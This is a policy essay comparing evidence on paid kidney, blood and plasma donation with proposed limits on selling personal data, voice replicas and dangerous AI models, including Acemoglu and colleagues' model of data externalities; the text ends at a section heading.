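Iran is the only country with a legal, government-regulated kidney market. *A Field Study of Donor Behavior in the Iranian Kidney Market* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2021) describes how it works. Patients and would-be sellers register with a non-profit association, which examines the seller, obtains formal consent and introduces the two. If doctors find them compatible, the patient and seller negotiate a price. The association guarantees payment up to a cap, which was 180 million rials (about $4,700) in August 2017, and the pair can privately agree on more. The government adds a payment called a "gift of altruism" and a year of insurance. Public university hospitals do the surgery for free. Only Iranians may take part.

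Supporters of Iran's system usually claim that it eliminated the transplant waiting list within about a decade. Critics answer that a waiting list includes only people whom a doctor has referred, so it left out Iranians with kidney failure who never reached a specialist. This is a fair objection to the word "eliminated", but it doesn't account for the difference between Iran and countries where referred patients wait for years.

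Opponents of payment also warn that it weakens donation after death. Iran legalised donation after brain death in 2000, twelve years after its kidney market opened, so payment may have delayed that reform. The reform still worked, and the share of kidneys from living unrelated donors fell from 86% in 2000 to 69% in 2010. By 2018, living donors of all kinds supplied about 40% of kidneys.

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi studied 215 people in Tehran who had sold a kidney or had signed up to sell one. They were poor, but not as poor as the labourers of Sargodha. Their household income averaged 15.2 million rials a month and 5.5% owned a home, compared with 37.3 million rials and 64% nationally. At the 2017 price cap, a kidney was worth about a year's household income. Four fifths were men, whereas most sellers in Chennai were women, some of whom said their husbands had forced them to sell.

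The researchers tested whether the sellers were rash. On tasks with real money at stake, the sellers were more patient than the average Iranian and took fewer risks, and their choices were about as consistent as those of people in earlier studies. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi suggest that a careful person in financial trouble may prefer selling a kidney to borrowing from a loan shark. The team later contacted 91 people it had first met before any surgery. Of these, 35 had sold a kidney, doctors had turned down 30, and 26 had changed their minds after signing up.

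None of this shows whether sellers were glad afterwards. The most negative evidence comes from Javaad Zargooshi, a urologist who interviewed 300 sellers in Kermanshah, Iran, and reported in 2001 that 85% would not do it again. His sellers lived in a poorer region and sold in the market's early years. Nobody has yet followed Iranian sellers for years alongside similar people who didn't sell, so it is still disputed whether sellers in the one legal market end up better or worse off.

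### Israel's 2008 law

Before 2008, Israeli insurers reimbursed patients for transplants abroad, even if the kidney came from a paid stranger. The 2008 Organ Transplant Act banned the organ trade and ended this reimbursement. It also gave people who sign a donor card some priority if they ever need an organ, and it modestly compensated living donors for lost earnings and other costs.

Jacob Lavee, a transplant surgeon who had pushed for Israel's law, published early results with colleagues in 2013. Israelis had 155 kidney transplants abroad in 2006 and 35 in 2011. Deceased donors rose from 7.8 to 11.4 per million people, and living donation also increased. Supporters of bans often cite these results.

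It is hard to say how much of this the ban achieved. The law rewarded giving as well as penalizing buying, and a companion law set clearer rules for declaring brain death. China, Pakistan and the Philippines all restricted transplants for foreigners in 2007 or 2008, so Israelis would have found fewer kidneys abroad anyway. A religious charity, Matnat Chaim, began recruiting living donors in 2009 and has since arranged many of the country's donations. Of these results, the fall in travel probably owes most to the law, since a patient without reimbursement has to pay the whole price of the operation. Enforcement was also easier in Israel than in most countries, because the state could stop a few insurers from paying and didn't need to catch brokers.

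### The size of the illegal trade

Nobody has measured the illegal trade well. Yosuke Shimazono, who reviewed the evidence for the World Health Organization, estimated that about 5% of people who received organs in 2005 had bought them abroad. Moazam and colleagues note that he found only 309 relevant documents from the previous five years, 243 of which were media reports. Global Financial Integrity, a research group in Washington, valued the trade in 2017 at between $840 million and $1.7 billion a year. Its calculation started from the World Health Organization's rough estimate that a tenth of transplants were illegal, so it is not independent evidence.

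Prosecutions are rare. The first American to be convicted under the 1984 act was Levy Izhak Rosenbaum, a broker in Brooklyn, who pleaded guilty in 2011 to arranging three sales for a total of $410,000 and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison. In 2023 a London court convicted the Nigerian senator Ike Ekweremadu, his wife and a doctor of conspiring to bring a young man to Britain for his kidney. There may be few cases because few people break the law or because the police seldom catch them. A satisfied buyer and seller have no reason to report each other, and a hospital may have no reason to doubt them if they claim to be cousins.

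### A price for an American kidney

In a 2007 article, the economists Gary Becker and Julio Elias estimated what it would cost to end the American kidney shortage by paying living donors. To find the payment that would leave a typical person no worse off after giving up a kidney, they added up three costs of donating.

| Cost to the seller | How Becker and Elias valued it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
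| Risk of dying in surgery | 1 in 1,000, times $5 million | $5,000 |
| Time off work | About four weeks at average earnings of $35,000 a year | $2,700 |
| Lower quality of life afterwards | An allowance, with little data behind it | $7,500 |
| Total | | $15,200 |

The $5 million is what economists call the value of a statistical life. Researchers estimate it from the extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. If 1,000 workers each want an extra $5,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying, the group receives $5 million for one expected death.

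Becker and Elias then assumed that many Americans face roughly these costs, so a payment just above $15,200, or about $25,000 in today's money, would attract many sellers. The country would need perhaps 22,000 more kidneys a year, about one for every 12,000 adults.

A 2024 study found that fewer than 1 in 10,000 American donors now die within 90 days of surgery, which would reduce the estimated cost of the risk of death to about $500. The allowance for quality of life looks less generous, because donors have an estimated lifetime risk of kidney failure of 0.9%, against 0.14% for equally healthy people who keep both kidneys. For someone who would pay $1 million to avoid kidney failure, avoiding the extra risk alone is worth about $7,600, though that risk lies decades ahead.

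A more serious objection is that the $15,200 figure is based on the average American, who would not be the typical seller. Someone who earns $15,000 a year loses less in wages and usually accepts less money for a given risk, so a flat payment attracts the poor first. Becker and Elias's method predicts this, and their opponents see it as the main problem with a market. The calculation also leaves out fear of surgery, objections from family and disgust, any of which could keep people from selling at that price. The ban has prevented anyone from testing the supply in the United States.

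Payment could also discourage people who now donate for free. If all 6,521 of them stopped, a public agency would have to buy about 28,000 kidneys a year instead of 22,000, for around $700 million at $25,000 each. Medicare already spends tens of billions a year on people with kidney failure. Losing the unpaid donors would therefore make this plan more expensive but still workable, as long as enough people were willing to sell.

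### Public opinion and the End Kidney Deaths Act

If disgust kept the ban in place, telling people about its drawbacks should make little difference. Elias, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis tested this in a 2015 survey experiment with 3,417 Americans. Support for paying donors was 52% among people told nothing about what payment might achieve, and a little over 70% among those who were told. That is a large shift for a short text, but the text described the benefits of payment, and people who had read about Chennai might have become less supportive.

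In 2019 the same three economists asked 2,666 Americans to choose between systems that would produce different numbers of extra transplants. Many supported or opposed paying donors regardless of the number, and about a fifth would support it only if the number was high enough. Respondents strongly preferred that a public agency pay rather than the patient.

The U.S. Congress' *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), a bill of roughly that kind, would give anyone who donates a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. The credit is refundable, so people who owe no tax would get the money too. It would cover kidneys removed from 2027 to 2036 and wouldn't count as "valuable consideration" under the 1984 ban. Spreading the payment over five years makes the offer less tempting to someone with a debt due next week. Since the money comes from the government and the donor can't know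 who receives the kidney, rich patients couldn't outbid poor ones.

*Malliotakis Reintroduces Bipartisan End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), from the office of Rep. Nicole Malliotakis, says the bill could save up to 100,000 people and between $10 billion and $37 billion of public money. To save that many people in ten years, the bill would have to attract about 10,000 donors a year, but only a few hundred Americans a year now give a kidney to a stranger.

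The bill has not had a vote. The American Nephrology Nurses Association's *119th Congress Legislative Tracking Chart* (2026) showed it still in committee on 1 September 2026, with 47 cosponsors from both parties. A supporters' newsletter, Saving Lives of Kidney Failure Patients' *Update on the End Kidney Deaths Act* (2026), had claimed 60 in March. Either way, the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The PKD Foundation (2026), a charity for people with an inherited kidney disease, reported in December that the Senate had unanimously passed a milder measure, the Living Donor Protection Act, which deals with donors' problems with insurance and medical leave but does not pay them.

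### How strong the evidence is

There is fairly good evidence that payment brings in kidneys. In Iran, a legal market has kept the waiting list short. But in 2010 Iran had 1,577 living unrelated donors, or about 21 per million people, and the United States now has about 19 unpaid living donors per million. Iran may not have needed more, since fewer of its patients were being treated for kidney failure. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think that payment would triple or quadruple the American rate, which is roughly the increase needed to end the shortage.

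Studies by several research teams in two countries have consistently found that kidney sellers do badly in markets without effective rules. These studies are weak evidence of how much of the harm comes from the sale, because no study compared sellers with similar people who kept their kidneys. The only evidence on regulated sales comes from Iran, and the findings there conflict.

The evidence is weakest on black markets. Bans in Pakistan and Israel probably cut the trade in kidneys for foreign patients sharply, since that trade depends on advertising, hospitals and insurers. The remaining trade is hidden, and experience in India and Pakistan suggests that some of it moves to countries that haven't yet passed a law against it.

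## What paying for blood and plasma has done

Studies of blood donation can include the comparison groups that the kidney studies lacked. Giving blood takes less than an hour and seldom does lasting harm, so researchers can offer a reward to some people and not to others, then count who donates. Many set out to test the claims of Richard Titmuss, whose 1970 book *The Gift Relationship* compared Britain, where nobody paid donors, with the United States, where a large share of the blood came from people who sold it.

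### Titmuss's predictions and Arrow's reply

Titmuss's case against payment yields three predictions: that it lowers the quality of the blood, reduces the supply and erodes people's willingness to give.

The prediction about quality had the best support at the time. No laboratory test could reliably detect hepatitis in donated blood, so doctors depended on donors to be honest about their health, and a donor who needed the money had a reason to lie. Titmuss (1971), in *The Gift of Blood*, wrote that the patient was in effect the laboratory for testing the blood. He estimated that sellers supplied about a third of American blood in 1965–67, or about half including the plasma that drug companies bought. About 9% came from people giving freely to strangers. Most other donors were repaying blood that they or a relative had received, or earning credit in case they needed some later. He called some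 of these figures "informed guesswork".

Readers disagree about what Titmuss claimed about supply. According to *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013), he never predicted that payment would bring in less blood, only that waste and administration would make the blood cost more. But he did link payment with shortages. According to Peter Singer's *Altruism and Commerce* (1973), an early defence of Titmuss's book, donations in England and Wales rose 31% between 1961 and 1967 and kept up with demand, while American banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less and paid blood didn't make up the difference.

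The economist Kenneth Arrow replied to Titmuss in 1972. According to AcaWiki's summary of his article, *Gifts and exchanges*, he accepted that paid donors have a reason to hide infections that unpaid donors lack. But he doubted that payment makes people less generous, because a market adds an option and anyone who wants to give can still give. He saw no evidence for the effect and asked for a theory of why it would happen.

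Singer argued that where money can buy blood, a patient no longer depends on the goodwill of strangers, and donors know it. A machine operator in Titmuss's survey of English donors said she gave blood because sick people can't get it from supermarkets. Singer also rejected Arrow's view that altruism is a scarce resource that society should use sparingly. Psychologists had found that people were more likely to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just seen a man helping someone else change a tyre, which suggests that altruism grows with use.

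Singer admitted that this evidence was inconclusive, but he thought it unreasonable to demand much more because nobody can run a controlled experiment on national blood systems. Researchers still cannot do this, but they have since run experiments on tens of thousands of individual donors.

### Experiments with small rewards

*Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, by Mellström and Johannesson, reports the most cited experiment supporting Titmuss. The researchers invited 262 students at Gothenburg University in Sweden who were not yet blood donors to take the health examination that Sweden requires of new donors. They randomly assigned the students to be offered nothing, 50 kronor (about $7), or a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

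| Offer | All students who agreed | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 52% | About a third |
| $7 | 33% | 30% | About a third |
| $7 to keep or give to charity | 44% | 53% | About a third |

The drop from 43% to 33% was small enough to be chance. The drop among women was statistically significant, and people usually cite it as proof that payment drives out giving. That result is fragile because it amounts to about 11 women, with about 50 in each group, and because Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare the sexes. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find a difference somewhere. Niza and colleagues note that larger studies have not reproduced the drop among women.

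One theory of crowding out holds that payment weakens the inner wish to do good. On that theory, the charity option should have made no difference, because a student who took the $7 could always have given it to charity afterwards. Mellström and Johannesson preferred the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's suggestion that people do good partly to look good. On this account, accepting cash makes the motive ambiguous, and publicly giving it away removes the ambiguity. Among students offered this option who agreed to the examination, 77% of the women and 69% of the men chose the charity. Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation*, concluded that linking blood campaigns to humanitarian aid could raise the supply at little extra cost.

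American data point the other way. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives in northern Ohio and ran a field experiment with gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15. Rewards brought in more donors, and bigger rewards had a larger effect. The share of donors whom the Red Cross had to turn away did not rise. However, much of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive that offered nothing, so the region gained fewer donors than the drives offering rewards did.

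*Rewarding Altruism?*, an earlier version of this work by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, also reported that people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate later than people who received none. This is some of the better evidence for Titmuss's claim about giving, although the rewards still increased donations overall. In contrast, *Blood Donations and Incentives*, by Goette and Stutzer, reports that donations did not fall after a Swiss experiment with over 10,000 previous donors ended. Lottery tickets had increased donations during the experiment, especially among less motivated donors.

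### Why two reviews disagreed

Two reviews of this evidence appeared in 2013 and reached opposite conclusions. Niza and colleagues found seven randomised trials with 93,328 participants and could combine five of them. Their pooled odds ratio was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63). This means that if 10 in 100 people would donate without a reward, about 12 would donate with one, though the true number could plausibly be from 9 to 15. They concluded that rewards had no effect and that Titmuss was right to call them inefficient.

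That conclusion is too strong. A range of 9 to 15 rules out a large fall in donations, but not a useful rise. The pooled analysis also seems to contain an error. Niza and colleagues list an odds ratio of 1.14, in favour of payment, for the Swedish trial, the only one in the analysis that offered cash, but the trial's percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.65. Correcting this would lower the pooled estimate a little.

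The other review, by the economists who had studied the Ohio blood drives, appeared in *Science*. Mario Macis summarised it in a World Bank blog post, reporting that 18 of 19 kinds of reward in field studies from four countries increased donations. These ranged from T-shirts to a paid day off work. This count is weak evidence of how well the rewards worked, and several of the studies were the reviewers' own. But the review covered more evidence than Niza and colleagues' did, because it was not limited to randomised trials.

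Macis suggested several reasons why earlier research had found the opposite. Much of it asked people what they would do instead of observing what they did. Donors in surveys said they would like a free cholesterol test, for instance, but it was the only reward that failed when researchers offered it. Students who know they are in an experiment may also worry more about how they look to others. The type of reward probably matters too. Researchers offered Gothenburg students cash for a health examination, while the Red Cross gave donors gift cards just for turning up, which they could take as a thank-you. In an Italian survey that Niza and colleagues describe, donors said they would stop giving if they received €10 in cash, but not if they received a €10 voucher.

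Small gifts probably bring in somewhat more blood, though part of the gain at any one drive comes from donors who would otherwise have given at a nearby one. There is little sign that such gifts reduce the supply. The trials that Niza and colleagues reviewed offered no more than $15, so we can't tell from them what would happen if hospitals paid $100 a pint.

Titmuss had more influence on policy than on this research. Healy, in *Last Best Gifts*, credits his book with prompting the United States to reorganise its blood supply around volunteers. Congress did not ban the sale of blood, but since 1978 federal rules have required each unit to be labelled as coming from a paid or a volunteer donor. Hospitals have avoided blood with the paid label. Gift cards that donors can't resell or exchange for cash don't count as payment.

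### Whether payment makes blood less safe

Payment may make blood less safe by attracting people who are more likely to carry an infection and by giving infected people a reason to hide it. Experiments with small gifts are a poor test of either effect. In Ohio, the Red Cross rejected 0.12% of donations at drives that advertised a gift card and 0.14% at drives that didn't. But Titmuss was mostly worried about first-time donors, and Niza and colleagues point out that the donors in both trials that measured quality had given before.

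Lithuania is more informative, because its blood service moved from mostly paid to mostly unpaid donors after the country joined the European Union. MacKay, Schiltz and Vandekerckhove (2024), in *Limited evidence, lasting decisions*, cite research showing that signs of infection were more common in paid than in unpaid Lithuanian donations from 2013 to 2017. They argue for unpaid donation and have an interest in it. All three work for the Belgian Red Cross in Flanders, which relies on volunteers, and they had funding from its research foundation and from the European Blood Alliance, an association of non-profit blood services. The finding also doesn't show why paid donations were worse, and the people who came for money may have been poorer and less healthy. The reason may not matter to a blood service, since it gets more infected blood either way.

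Laboratory tests now catch nearly all infected blood, but they miss some very recent infections. Most hospitals also have no way to remove viruses from red blood cells before a transfusion. So the donor's health and honesty still matter, though less than they did in 1970.

Medicines made from plasma, the liquid part of blood, have a worse history but have improved more. Manufacturers pool plasma from thousands of people to make treatments such as clotting factors and immunoglobulin, the antibodies given to people with weak immune systems. One infected donor could contaminate a whole batch, and in the 1970s and 1980s many people with haemophilia caught HIV and hepatitis C from such products. MacKay and colleagues note that products from countries with paid donors had higher infection rates.

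Manufacturers now treat plasma with heat or with solvents and detergents, and pass it through very fine filters, which the proteins in plasma survive. In 2002 the European medicines regulator found no evidence that paying donors raised the risk of infection from properly screened and treated plasma products. MacKay and colleagues are right that paying may still bring in more infected plasma, but any virus should be gone before the medicine reaches a patient. Titmuss's safety argument is therefore fairly weak for plasma medicines. It is stronger for transfusions, because red cells would not survive the same treatment.

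### Countries that ban payment and import the medicine

*The blood feud* (Jaworski, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of paid plasma. Its author, the philosopher Peter Jaworski, also wrote *Markets without Limits* with Jason Brennan. He discloses consulting fees from CSL Behring, which makes plasma medicines, and travel support from Grifols, which makes them and runs plasma centres.

Centres collect plasma with a machine that returns the red cells to the donor, so people can give plasma far more often than whole blood. Jaworski reports that paid donors supply nearly 90% of the plasma used for medicines and that the United States alone supplies 67%. Only five countries have consistently collected enough for their own patients, and all five allow payment: the United States, Germany, Austria, Hungary and the Czech Republic. The European Union depends on American plasma for nearly 40% of its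 needs, even though its four members on that list have a surplus.

| Place | Policy on paying plasma donors | Dependence on paid donors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Allows payment | Supplies 67% of the world's plasma for medicines |
| European Union | Four members pay; most do not | Gets nearly 40% of its plasma from the United States |
| Italy | Bans payment | Gets 38% of its plasma medicines from paid donors |
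| Australia | Bans payment | Imports medicines made from paid plasma |

These figures strongly suggest that paying donors brings in more plasma, but payment may not explain the whole difference. The five countries also let companies run collection centres, and the United States lets people donate unusually often. Jaworski treats the success of the five as a reason to copy them, and compares unpaid systems to a town whose volunteer fire brigade keeps having to call in paid firefighters from next door. The analogy is a good reply to the claim that altruism is the main purpose of collecting plasma, but it does little to answer the objection that plasma donors, unlike firefighters, have no contracts or pensions.

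A panel for Canada's health ministry reported in 2018 that collecting plasma in large volumes costs two to four times as much from volunteers as from paid donors.

MacKay and colleagues argue that patients and health services nevertheless get a better deal from unpaid systems. Between 2018 and 2023, the average price per gram of Privigen, an immunoglobulin made by CSL Behring, rose 88%, from €38.95 to €73.20, in European countries with private collection. It rose 24%, from €51.73 to €64.33, in those with only public or non-profit collection. The second group started out paying more, so its smaller rise may just reflect prices converging. Differences in how governments negotiate drug prices may also have played a part. MacKay and colleagues concede that their data can't show cause and effect.

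They also found that private collection fell more than public collection between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic began. A drop like that can leave patients short of plasma in a country that depends on a few foreign suppliers, even if the plasma is cheap in normal years.

### Donors' health and money

Plasma sellers face much smaller risks than kidney sellers, but they face them repeatedly. Removing plasma also removes antibodies, which the body needs time to replace. In a randomised trial in men, published in 2024, the average level of the main antibody fell below 6 grams per litre in the group that donated twice a week, the most American rules allow. In a 2025 study of people donating once a week, about a quarter fell below that level. Nobody has followed frequent donors for long enough to say how often this makes them ill, and Jaworski himself calls for long-term studies.

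This problem seems to come more from how often people donate than from payment. The Czech Republic pays donors but lets them give plasma only every two weeks, much like France, which doesn't pay. But money does affect how often people want to donate, so a country that pays needs to enforce a limit. European guidelines recommend at most 33 donations a year, while American rules allow 104.

American centres, which tend to open in poorer areas, typically pay $50 to $75 a donation, and some advertise that regular donors can earn $6,000 a year. Critics call this exploitation, and the lack of other options that troubled Radin and Satz is present here. But selling plasma also seems to help people through a bad month. The economists John Dooley and Emily Gallagher found that demand for payday loans fell by about 13% among young borrowers after a plasma centre opened nearby. By contrast, many kidney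 sellers in Chennai and Sargodha were still in debt years after the sale. The money from plasma may do more good because sellers can come back the next week and can stop at any time.

Jaworski estimates that donors receive 20% to 30% of the price of plasma, which is about $200 a litre. Payments of $50 to $75 for less than a litre suggest a somewhat larger share. If donors receive too little, a minimum fee would raise their share, whereas a ban on paying them would leave them with nothing.

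### Whether plasma centres take donors from blood drives

The World Health Organization, the European Blood Alliance and the American Red Cross have all warned that paid plasma will draw people away from giving blood for free. Their warning extends Titmuss's prediction that paying for blood would reduce unpaid blood donation.

The available evidence mostly contradicts the claim that paying for plasma reduces blood donations. Jaworski points to Germany, where plasma donations rose 12.7% from 2022 to 2023 and blood donations rose 2.6%. In the Czech Republic, companies began paying for plasma in late 2006. Plasma donations increased sevenfold between 2007 and 2010, while blood donations held steady. A study of individual donors in Brno found that people at first tended to switch from the public blood centre to the paid plasma centre. By 2012 more were switching the other way, as students found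 jobs and came to prefer the tax break given to the public centre's donors. Because the tax break is also a reward, the study doesn't cleanly compare paid with unpaid donation.

*Is Paid Plasma Crowding Out Voluntary Blood Donations?* also found no significant crowding out. It comes from GISME, an institute at Georgetown University's business school, where Jaworski teaches. Every 1,000 extra plasma donations were associated with 80 to 100 more blood donations, although this varied between cities. The plasma centres may not have caused the increase, because companies probably open them where the population is growing, and a growing city gains blood donors anyway.

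MacKay and colleagues have a different worry, that payment is hard to reverse once it starts. In a German survey, 77% of paid donors said they would stop if the payments stopped. This is a good reason to be careful about starting, since a government that later changed its mind could face a shortage. The survey doesn't show that payment made anyone less generous, because people who came for the money would leave without it, and some of them would never have given for free.

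### Canada's argument over an exemption

After contaminated blood products infected thousands of people in Canada with HIV and hepatitis C, a public inquiry led by the judge Horace Krever recommended in 1997 that blood services should not pay donors except in rare circumstances. Ontario banned payment in 2014 and British Columbia followed in 2018, but Canada continued to import medicines made from plasma from paid American donors.

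The policy has since loosened. Alberta repealed its ban in December 2020. In 2022 Canadian Blood Services, the non-profit that runs the blood supply outside Quebec, signed an agreement allowing Grifols to collect plasma as its agent, including in Ontario. Ontario's law exempts Canadian Blood Services, and both organisations say the exemption also covers Grifols. Opponents such as the Ontario Health Coalition call this a way around the ban. Supporters reply that Canadian patients already depend on paid donors in places like Texas, so it makes little sense to refuse to pay donors in Toronto.

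*Paying Blood Donors in the 21st Century*, a January 2026 column in the magazine of AABB, an international association of blood banks, describes the Canadian debate as being about trust and national identity as much as ethics. Its writer, Ludwig Frontier, works in marketing for Macopharma, which makes transfusion equipment.

The exemption also shows how a ban can depend on one definition. Ontario's legislators presumably had a non-profit service in mind, and a few more words would have settled whether the exemption covered its agents.

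### When a ban moves the buying abroad

Frontier calls the European position an "ethical outsourcing paradox" because governments refuse to pay donors at home and then rely on donors whom companies pay elsewhere. Jaworski calls this hypocrisy, but whether that charge is fair depends on the reason for the ban.

If a government bans payment on the grounds that it exploits poor donors, or that putting a price on parts of people's bodies degrades them, importing medicine made from paid plasma undermines the ban. A poor donor in El Paso is no better off than a poor donor in Rome. If the aim is to protect a country's own tradition of giving, imports weaken the case for a ban less, because patients in Rome can get their medicine while Italians go on donating for free. But most defenders of bans claim a broader aim, and evidence from Germany and the Czech Republic suggests that paid plasma does little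 harm to that tradition.

Jaworski reports that every country using plasma medicines relies on paid plasma for some of them. No ban on payment has ended that reliance, because refusing the imports would leave patients with immune deficiencies untreated. Israel was able to cut kidney purchases abroad by stopping its insurers from reimbursing them, but health services buy plasma medicines themselves, openly and in bulk.

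The trade is also spreading to new countries. Ukraine began paid collection in 2020, the same year that Egypt formed a partnership with Grifols to collect plasma, and Uzbekistan began paying donors in 2025. If such countries start to export, European buyers may come to rely on donors who are poorer than American ones and have weaker legal protection. An importing government can't pass laws for those donors, but as a large customer it could refuse to buy plasma from centres that let people donate twice a week, and accept that the medicine would cost more.

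## Deciding whether that evidence applies to AI

In *Opinion 4/2017* (2017), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU body that advises lawmakers on privacy, compared the trade in personal data with the trade in organs. The EU was considering a consumer law under which people could in effect pay for online services with their data. The EDPS accepted that such a market might exist, "just like there is, tragically, a market for live human organs", but did not want legislation to endorse it.

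That is a moral comparison. The evidence on kidneys and plasma can help predict the effects of a ban on selling AI inputs or capabilities only as far as recordings, voice replicas and models resemble kidneys in the ways that affect how such a ban works, and in several of those ways they don't.

### Organs, data and models side by side

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that limits on trading data are unusually wasteful because data, unlike kidneys, are non-rival, meaning that many people can use the same data without using them up. In their example, software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer improves as it learns from more labelled images. If each hospital's software can learn only from that hospital's patients, every hospital has worse software than it would if hospitals shared their images.

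Tonetti told the American Economic Association that forbidding companies to sell or share data protects privacy "in a really costly way". In the two economists' simulations, letting people own their data and sell it to many companies came close to the best possible outcome. But their model leaves out companies that use data to charge some customers more or refuse them insurance, so it probably understates the case for limits.

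Data is also hard to sell because it can be copied. A buyer can't judge a data set without looking at it, but once she has seen it she can keep a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call this the verification paradox and give it as one reason the trade depends on brokers.

| Feature | Kidney | Blood and plasma | Personal and training data | Voice or face replica | Dangerous model |
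|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does use consume it? | Yes | Yes, but the body replaces it | No | No | No |
| Can the buyer copy it? | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the buyer holds the files | Yes with published weights; no with paid access |
| Can the parties undo the transfer? | No | No, but the donor recovers | Partly: deleting a file doesn't remove its influence on a trained model | Partly: a licence can end, but copies may survive | Yes with paid access; no with published weights |
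| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the seller | The donor, and patients if the blood carries an infection | The seller and people who resemble her | The person, rival performers and people whom a fake deceives | Mostly strangers |
| How many could sell? | Most healthy adults, once each | Most healthy adults, many times | Nearly everyone, plus companies that hold their data | Nearly everyone, plus anyone with a recording | A small number of developers |
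| Does a shortage cost lives? | Yes | Yes | Seldom, except for medical data | No | Seldom |
| How visible is a trade? | It needs a hospital | It needs a collection centre | Most deals are private | The replica may be public, but the deal seldom is | The developer sees its customers, but not who runs published weights |

The row on harm has the most bearing on which rule to choose, because it decides whether a law can safely leave gifts alone.

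### Giving away a dangerous model

The kidney rule can permit gifts because a donated kidney does outsiders no harm. The donor accepts the risk and one patient benefits.

When a developer gives away a model that can find security holes in hospital software, most of the risk falls on strangers rather than the developer. Publishing the model also lets anyone download it. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would use it to attack a hospital. A developer with 2,000 paying customers has about a 2% chance of having such a person among them, and may notice the misuse and cut off access. If the developer instead publishes the weights and a million people download them, about ten will be attackers, and nobody can take the model back from them.

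Payment is an imperfect way to screen customers, though. A criminal can use a stolen card, and a developer that earns money on every request has a reason not to check its customers too carefully.

A ban on selling access would backfire if the developer then published the weights, perhaps to win users for its other products or to undercut a rival. The developer might instead keep the model to itself or never build it, because training a leading model costs so much that few companies would do it without expecting revenue. But a dangerous ability usually comes in a model that has other uses. A ban on only the dangerous uses would leave enough revenue to justify building the model, and a ban on selling any access would deprive the public of all the harmless uses.

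### How one person's sale exposes another

Data sales also harm outsiders, though less visibly. This harm is an externality, a cost or benefit of a trade that falls on people outside it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models an externality that arises because people resemble each other, so data about one person help a company predict another.

Their opening example has two people and a company, and the dollar amounts here are added for clarity. Suppose the company would pay up to $100 for a complete picture of either Ann or Ben. Ann values her privacy at $50 and Ben values his at $300. If they had nothing in common, the company would buy only Ann's data, which would be the best outcome.

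Now suppose that the traits the company wants to predict have a correlation of 0.95 between Ann and Ben, where 0 means no relationship and 1 an exact match. Ann's data reveal a share of Ben's information equal to the square of the correlation, or about 90%. Once Ann has sold, Ben has only the other 10% to protect, so he will accept about $29 for his data. Ben's sale likewise reveals about 90% of Ann's information, so she will accept about $5 instead of $50.

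| | Ann | Ben | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | +$5 | +$29 | −$34 | $0 |
| Privacy lost or information gained | −$50 | −$300 | +$200 | −$150 |
| Result | −$45 | −$271 | +$166 | −$150 |

Ann and Ben both sold willingly, and both are worse off than if nobody could sell. This resembles Rippon's argument about kidneys, except that Ben is harmed even without someone like a landlord pressuring him to sell. Ben's last 10% is worth only about $10 to the company, but it pays him $29 because his sale lowers Ann's price by $45.

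As the correlation approaches 1, both prices approach zero, however much Ben values his privacy. If he valued it at $1,000, the company would not buy from him. It would pay Ann $50 and still learn 90% of what there is to know about him.

In the full model each person's data contain some random error, so no single sale reveals everything and prices fall more slowly. Two perfectly similar people each get a third of what either would get alone, and ten such people each get less than 2% of that amount. A low price for personal data is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy.

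This result depends heavily on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that when more than one outcome is stable, the company gets the one it prefers. At prices of $5 and $29, for example, Ann and Ben could also both refuse, and then neither would want to change their mind. The assumption is reasonable for millions of strangers, but much less so for a union of actors that can agree to hold out.

### When closing the market helps

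In this example, closing the market raises total welfare if Ben values his privacy at more than $150. If he values it at less than that, his net loss is smaller than the $50 that the company and Ann could together gain from her data.

The general condition divides people into a low group, who value their privacy less than the company values information about them, and a high group, who value it more. Everyone in the low group sells. Call the company's valuation 1 and a person's own valuation v. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that closing the market raises welfare if:

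sum over the high group of (v − 1) × what the low group's sales reveal about each person > sum over the low group of (1 − v) × what everyone's sales would reveal about each person

The left side is the least harm the market can do to people who want privacy, and the right side is the most good it can do with everyone else's data. The condition can hold even when correlations are low. For example, if there are two communities of ten people, one with a v of 0.9 and the other with a v of 3, and the correlation within each is 0.05, the condition holds with a correlation of 0.12 between them.

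The market works well if the people who care most about privacy have data unrelated to anybody else's. Total surplus is also positive if nobody's v exceeds 1, but that total includes the company's profit. If Ben valued his privacy at $80, the sales would create $70 of surplus, all of it for the company, while Ann lost $45 and Ben $72. A legislature that cares mainly about the people in the data might close the market even then.

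A tax set separately for each person would work better than closing the market but is impractical, so the paper proposes a trusted intermediary that removes whatever a person's data reveal about others before passing the data on. Competition between companies doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

Spillovers can also be good for outsiders. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) models a shop that shares customer records with a second seller, such as an insurer. If the records suggest that customers of a certain type won't pay much, the insurer lowers its price for everyone of that type, and if they suggest the opposite, it raises the price. Sun finds that the best rule, ahead of both a ban and no regulation, lets each customer veto the use of other people's records in setting his or her own price. That might work for insurance quotes, but it is hard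 to see how one person could veto another's influence on a model trained on data from fifty million people.

### How a ban can raise prices

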